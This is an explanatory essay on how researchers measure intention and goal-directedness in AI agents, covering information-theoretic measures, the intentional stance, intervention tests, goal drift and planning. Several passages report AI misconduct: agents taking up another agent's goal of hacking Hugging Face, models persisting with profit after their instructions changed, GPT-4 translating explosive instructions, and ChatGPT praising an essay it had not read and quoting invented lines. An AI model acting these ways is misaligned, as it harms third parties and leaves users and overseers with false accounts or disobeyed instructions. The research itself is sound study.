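If a single number can stand for so many things, it may be better to measure several things separately. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action* (2026), propose five measures, based on neuroscience findings about how intentional actions differ from reactions to a stimulus. These measures use only records of what an agent did and what was happening around it, and assume no goals, whereas programs that recognise intentions often start from a set of possible goals and calculate how probable each one is.

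Their measures come from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin.

- Conflict is the uncertainty that remains about an agent's next action when one knows its surroundings. A robot that is equally likely to take either of two routes has a conflict of 1 bit.
- Control is the agent's resistance to distractions. For an action *a* and an event *e*, they calculate log₂(P(*a* | *e*) / P(*a*)), which is negative if the event makes the action less likely. Suppose a robot drives on 80% of the time, but only 20% of the time when someone waves at it. If someone waves and it drives on anyway, the result is log₂(0.2 / 0.8) = −2, which adds 2 bits to its control.
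- Memory is how much the agent's past actions reduce the uncertainty about its next one.
- Endogeny is high when no single event provides much information about the next action, given the previous action. It is meant to exclude agents that simply react to a trigger.
- Complexity is the information that events provide together but not separately. Suppose a robot leaves the depot when exactly one of two lamps is lit, and each lamp is on half the time at random. Either lamp alone provides no information about what the robot will do, but both together settle it.

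An action counts as more intentional the more fully it has all five features. None of them is enough by itself. An agent that picks its actions by throwing a die has plenty of conflict, but this is not usually a sign of intention. Pandžić and colleagues have not yet tested the measures on real or simulated agents, but they predict these results for four kinds:

| Agent | Conflict | Control | Memory | Endogeny | Complexity |
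|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | High | None | Low | Low | Low |
| Reacts by reflex | Low | None | Low | Low | Low |
| Learns which actions earn reward, without a model of the world | Medium | Some | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Plans with a model of the world | Medium | Strong | High | High | High |

Separate measures show weaknesses that an average could hide. The lamp robot only follows a simple rule, and it has no conflict and no memory, but its high scores for endogeny and complexity could still give it a good average. However, separate measures don't put agents in a single order. If one agent has more memory and another has more control, neither is more intentional overall unless someone decides how much each feature counts. Pandžić and colleagues describe intentional action as a region in the space of possible scores but don't specify its boundaries, so anyone who needs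 to decide whether an action is intentional would have to choose five thresholds instead of one.

One of the predictions also seems to conflict with the definitions. An agent that acts at random ignores every event around it, so no single event provides any information about its next action. Its endogeny should therefore be high according to the formula, but the table predicts low endogeny.

A more serious problem arises with completely consistent agents. The courier robot compares its three options and takes the corridor every time, so its choice of route is never uncertain and its conflict is 0. Past actions and present events have no uncertainty to reduce, so its memory and complexity are also 0, and no distraction ever makes the corridor less likely. On this record, a robot that had worked out the best route would look the same as one that could only turn left. An investigator could get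 more informative scores by varying the robot's surroundings, for example by blocking the corridor on some days.

Pandžić and colleagues mention criminal law as a field where people need to know how intentional an action was. But the difference between direct and oblique intent depends on the defendant's attitude to a particular result, such as the deaths of the passengers. None of the five measures refers to a particular result, so even all five scores together could not show whether the courier robot was aiming at the delivery or the scratch.

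## Whether behaviour is enough to show an intention

Two courier robots could behave identically in every possible situation. One runs a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program and keeps the delivery on its intention stack. The other looks up each movement in an enormous table that pairs every possible history of sensor readings with one. Watching the robots would never reveal a difference, so whether the second robot intends to deliver the parcel depends on what an intention is.

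For Bratman and the designers of BDI programs, an intention is a state inside the agent that prompts a search for means, rules out conflicting options and resists reconsideration. The first robot has such a state. No entry in the second robot's table has these effects, so on this view that robot only behaves as if it intended the delivery. A policy learned through reinforcement learning may be more like the table than the stack, but it is hard to tell from outside.

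Dennett's intentional stance leads to the opposite answer. Someone who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, hold that a system has a mental state to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. On their view, an explicit representation inside the system might be enough for a belief, but it is not necessary. For example, a chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can plan for this habit even if nothing inside the program represents such attacks. By the same reasoning, the robot with the table intends the delivery if we can predict where it will go by assuming that it does.

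Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, finds the stance increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent, not a human, supplied it. That incident would be hard to explain without mentioning goals. But those who think intention requires an inner state can agree that the description is useful and still ask whether it is literally true.

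### Guaranteeing an outcome and watching the agent

Under the subjective definition of Ward and colleagues, guaranteeing an intended outcome would make some alternative policy at least as good for the agent. Under their behavioural definition, an agent intends an outcome if it actually changes its policy once someone guarantees that outcome. An investigator can therefore test for intention without knowing the agent's utilities. As before, the outcome can be one of several that are guaranteed together, provided that no smaller set would produce the change.

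Suppose an investigator does not know what the courier robot values. A colleague promises to deliver the parcel by hand, whatever the robot does, in exactly those cases where a trip down the corridor would have succeeded. The robot then stops using the corridor, because its other options are now worth more to it. If the investigator instead arranges for the floor to be scratched whatever the robot does, the robot still uses the corridor. The investigator can conclude that the robot intended the delivery and not the scratch, without learning how much it values either.

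Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions always agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility however someone alters its surroundings. It must also keep its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

The proof starts from the fact that guaranteeing an outcome at the value the original policy would give it does not change what that policy is worth. If an optimal agent then switches to another policy, the guarantee must have made an alternative at least as good, which is what the subjective definition requires. Conversely, if the guarantee makes an alternative better, an optimal agent has to switch. If it makes the alternative only equally good, the second condition ensures that the agent switches.

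Ties do occur, as with the robot that cares only about scratches. If a scratch were certain whatever the robot did, and it stayed in the corridor anyway, the behavioural test would fail to detect the robot's only goal.

Few real systems are robustly optimal, and Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may ascribe intentions to anything that adapts. They consider it more appropriate to ascribe intentions the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. A thermostat leaves the heating off when the sun warms the room, so on a loose reading it intends the room to be warm. Its rule stays the same while its behaviour changes, but that is also true of a neural network after training. The thermostat's limits would show, as Levine describes, if someone wired it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, because it would then respond to a cold room by making it colder.

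### Coins, bananas and a translation

In CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game, the player has to get past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The player normally starts at the left end of a level, and the coin is at the right end. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels like this and then moved the coin. The agent carried on to the end of the level even when they put the coin directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent had not intended to get the coin, because making the coin easy to get did not change its policy. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so this agent did intend to get the coin.

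On ordinary levels, both agents run to the right and collect the coin, so watching them play those levels would not reveal the difference that the experiment found. Ward and colleagues could not check every set of outcomes, so strictly they showed only that the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the first agent's policy. The result also does not establish what that agent did intend. It could have been trying to reach the end of the level or just moving right, and telling these apart would take another experiment, such as a level that ends on the left.

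Ward and colleagues also tried the test in 2024 on GPT-4, a language model. They gave it a prompt, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of its response changed. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 advised calling an emergency number and warned against self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

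In another demonstration, GPT-4 was given the goal of making the user say "banana". It answered a question about breakfast by hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user suggested a banana, but not if the user suggested an apple. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation towards monkeys until the user said the word, and then towards bananas. This is how an agent should behave if it intends the means as well as the end.

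The last case went less well. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refused. Guaranteeing that the user had the knowledge changed what GPT-4 did, so the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised the text as instructions for C-4 until the user mentioned it, much as Chisholm's nephew did not recognise the pedestrian as his uncle. In that case, the verdict is wrong. Or GPT-4 may have known what the text was and prioritised being helpful, until the mention of C-4 led it to prioritise avoiding harm. In that case, it may have intended to give the user the knowledge after all.

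On either reading, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. An intervention in a causal model changes one variable and leaves the agent's values unchanged, but a sentence in a prompt can also give a language model new evidence or a new priority. One could test for this with a sentence that mentions C-4 without implying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 also refused then, the guarantee would not have caused the change in its behaviour.

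### Beliefs and goals from the same choices

In the translation case, either a change in beliefs or a change in goals could explain the refusal. The same difficulty arises with the courier robot. Suppose an investigator knows the robot's utilities, gradually lowers the corridor's chance of success, and keeps the robot informed. The robot switches to the lift when that chance falls below 0.7. At 0.7, the corridor is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, so the robot must think that the lift is also worth 6 and therefore works 60% of the time.

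Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt developed this idea into a theorem. As Levine explains, an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its surroundings reveals, through its choices, an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility. If it always does as well as possible, the model is exact. But the investigator has to know the utility function to recover the model. A robot that valued a scratch at −2 and thought the lift worked half the time would also switch at 0.7, since 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 0.5 × 10. Without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour alone.

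The theorem also leaves open whether the model exists anywhere inside the agent. The robot with the table would reveal one just as well.

We can usually guess an animal's goals, so we can infer its beliefs from what it does. Smith and colleagues point out that we are much less sure what drives a language model, if anything does. Its beliefs also change easily with the context, and it may respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. In an ordinary conversation, all of its actions are utterances, so we have no other behaviour to compare with what it asserts. Models that use tools and carry out tasks may provide better evidence.

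### Effort and persistence

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use the abilities they have towards a goal that someone gives them. Their score compares a model's average result with two others:

GD = (R_model − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_able is the result the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. The formula resembles the intention quotient, except that the top of the scale is the model's own best result rather than the best possible result, so a model that is bad at a task can still score 1.

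In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the highest tower it could. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, with random errors of around 10%. The researchers separately tested how well it could estimate a block's height when that was its only task, and used the results to simulate the towers it could have built. As an invented example, if random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's own 16.5 cm, it would score 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

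Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on four such tasks in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when height estimation was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. The models ranked in much the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait.

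But Everitt and colleagues measure only effort towards the goal in the prompt, so their score doesn't show what a model is aiming at. They note that training may have given the models other goals, such as keeping their answers short. The courier robot would score 1 for scratching the floor, as it did on the intention quotient.

Intentions are also supposed to last, and this has become easier to study as agents take on longer tasks. By May 2026, according to figures Levine cites, the longest software tasks that AI systems could complete about half the time took a skilled person around sixteen hours.

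Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They explicitly took the intentional stance and made no claims about the models' internal workings. Each model's instructions set a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The models then received news stories and emails that encouraged the opposite, though never as direct orders. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget invested in line with the goal, compared with a run without pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models to ignore everything else reduced the drift considerably.

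Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation for 30 steps with a range of models, and only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, drifted noticeably. They then had the other models continue for ten steps from a record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Several carried on drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

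In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before acting was much better at switching.

Persistence is therefore ambiguous evidence of commitment. A model that goes on pursuing profit after its instructions have changed is like a blindly committed courier that delivers a parcel after the customer has cancelled. And a model that continues another model's drift may only be repeating a pattern in the text. Arike and colleagues found that drift occurred alongside a growing tendency to repeat such patterns as the record got longer. But such an agent also keeps its plans in the record. GPT-5.1 came closest to treating the record as its own plans with some entries written by someone else.

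### Plans that change the output

Other researchers look for plans in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began, and the model wrote a different line when the "rabbit" representation was suppressed.

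*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a representation as a plan only if it causes both a later word and the words that prepare for it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may be active early and lead to "Austin", but the model would have produced "is" anyway. "Someone who handles financial records is" provides a better test, because the model has to choose "an" instead of "a" to prepare for "accountant".

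Hanna and Ameisen ran this test on five Qwen-3 models. The smallest two always chose "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. When they switched off the features that represented the planned word, models that had been choosing "an" correctly became less likely to do so. When they made those features five times as strong in cases where a model had failed, the model became much more likely to choose "an". The models planned less in couplets, where they often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom built the line around it.

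A model can also contain information about a later word without using it, so finding that information doesn't show that the model has a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in large models from three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because these models relied on the last word of the first line.

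Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a case more like the courier robot. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, the agent ignored the key in most runs but still picked it up in 17%. This is close to Ward and colleagues' test, since an agent that wants a key only to open a door should ignore it once the way is open.

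Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the grid from the agent's activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many of the agent's errors came from false beliefs about where things were. After the agent had reasoned about its route, a decoder predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, against 25% by chance. But altering the activations in a single layer did not change the agent's moves, so it is unclear whether the agent was using the decoded information.

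The couplet and "accountant" experiments found a small-scale version of the inner state that the first side requires, one that shapes the steps leading to its own fulfilment. But these plans concern a word and last for a line at most. None of the experiments found a state that lasted through a long task and ruled out other options.

### Objections to attributing goals at all

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that anyone can measure goals objectively, whether from a system's behaviour or from its internal workings. They mainly criticise a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it maximises some utility function. The standard example is a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, and we can't distinguish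 a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering about. We also can't distinguish them if the cheese, like a black hole, pulls the mouse in whichever way it turns.

It is harder to decide how specifically to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its movements fit all three. Looking inside the mouse would not settle this either, because researchers who train a classifier to detect goals must first decide which examples have goals. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes only how well a formal model fits a system.

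The first two cases are manageable. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect, and the scope of agency similarly drops to 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply, however, that what counts as affecting something depends on the model. Experiments can rule out some descriptions of a goal, for instance by offering the mouse other food, but they will never leave only one. The same is true of people. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who believes they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether this person believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or somewhere in the bedroom. A defender of the intentional stance can accept that observers choose descriptions, as long as observers don't also choose which predictions come true. For example, someone who thinks the courier robot wants to scratch floors will predict its behaviour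 wrongly once a mat is laid.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not morally responsible for what they produce because they cannot commit themselves to anything. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software picks one, usually at random. This random draw varies the output but is not a decision. Nor does a model treat its outputs as its own. It may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. For Keshet, the intentional stance only helps us predict such a system. The system's states mean nothing to it, just as a thermometer's reading means something only to the people who use it.

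Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but a system with a random step may still make choices. Developers can remove the randomness by always picking the most probable word, and nobody would think that this alone turned the model into an agent. How the model produces the probabilities is more relevant, and in some models a word planned in advance helps produce them.

Keshet also requires much more than the BDI tradition. A BDI robot's stack presumably means nothing to the robot either, so the robot would probably fail Keshet's requirements too. BDI commitment requires only that an adopted goal constrains the agent's later actions. A system could have such commitments without being responsible for anything.

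A chatbot's fluent statements are weak evidence that it has intentions. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think that social conventions give a chatbot's text its ordinary meaning, whether or not the chatbot intends anything. They reject the view, held by many philosophers, that words are meaningful only if someone intends to communicate with them. On that view, we might infer intentions from a chatbot's meaningful text.

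In one of their examples, from 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT's output included a promise to judge them by reading them as an editor would. ChatGPT then praised an essay it had not retrieved and later quoted lines she had never written. The promise was meaningful, but ChatGPT did not act on it. Some agents do carry out the steps they list, but the example shows that evidence of an intention has to come from what happens after a plan is announced.

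### Observations that would favour each side

Much of what an agent does fits both views. Suppose someone switches off the courier robot halfway down the corridor and switches it on again an hour later, and it continues to the recipient's door. It may have kept its plan, but a robot that compares its options afresh at every moment would also continue, because the door is still the best place to take the parcel. Everitt and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, in which a half-built tower fell down and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, models with higher goal-directedness scores tended to rebuild more. But the instruction to build a tower was still in the prompt, so a model could start again without having kept any plan of its own.

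Resuming a plan is better evidence of an intention when a fresh comparison of the options would favour something else. Suppose the robot is on its way to the lift when someone clears the corridor, so that turning back is now worth 6.5 and continuing to the lift is worth 6. A robot that compares its options afresh will turn back, but one with a plan in Bratman's sense will normally keep going unless the difference is large enough to make it reconsider. If the agent is a language model, the plan may exist only in its written record. To test this, investigators could delete the sentence that records the decision and see whether the agent still follows the plan.

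Filtering out incompatible options needs a similar test. A robot that plans to be at the lift at three o'clock should turn down another job for the same time, but so will one that compares both jobs and finds the new one less valuable. To tell them apart, the investigator can gradually raise the value of the new job. The robot that compares jobs will accept as soon as the new one is worth more, while the planner will still turn down some better jobs. If the planner rules these out in advance, there should also be no internal sign that it estimated their value.

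It would be hard to deny that an agent had an inner state of intention if a single change affected its planning, its choice of other tasks and its expectations together. If someone deletes a delivery from a BDI robot's intention stack, the robot stops looking for routes, becomes free to take a three o'clock job that conflicted with the delivery, and should no longer expect the parcel to arrive. The view that intentions are inner states would gain strong support if removing a pattern of activations from a language model had the same effects on a goal the model had been pursuing for hours.

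The intentional stance would gain support if a goal kept predicting an agent's behaviour in new surroundings, even though researchers could find no single internal state behind it. Arghal and colleagues found no significant difference in their agent's performance when they rotated or reflected the grid, as one would expect if the agent was trying to reach the goal square. The agent's attraction to useless keys fits that goal less well, and a habit picked up in training may explain it better.

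Smith and colleagues suggest a way to tell a learned habit from an aim, using the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog is trying to make its owner believe something, it should give up or try something else when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it has only learned that whining gets the door open, it will probably keep whining.
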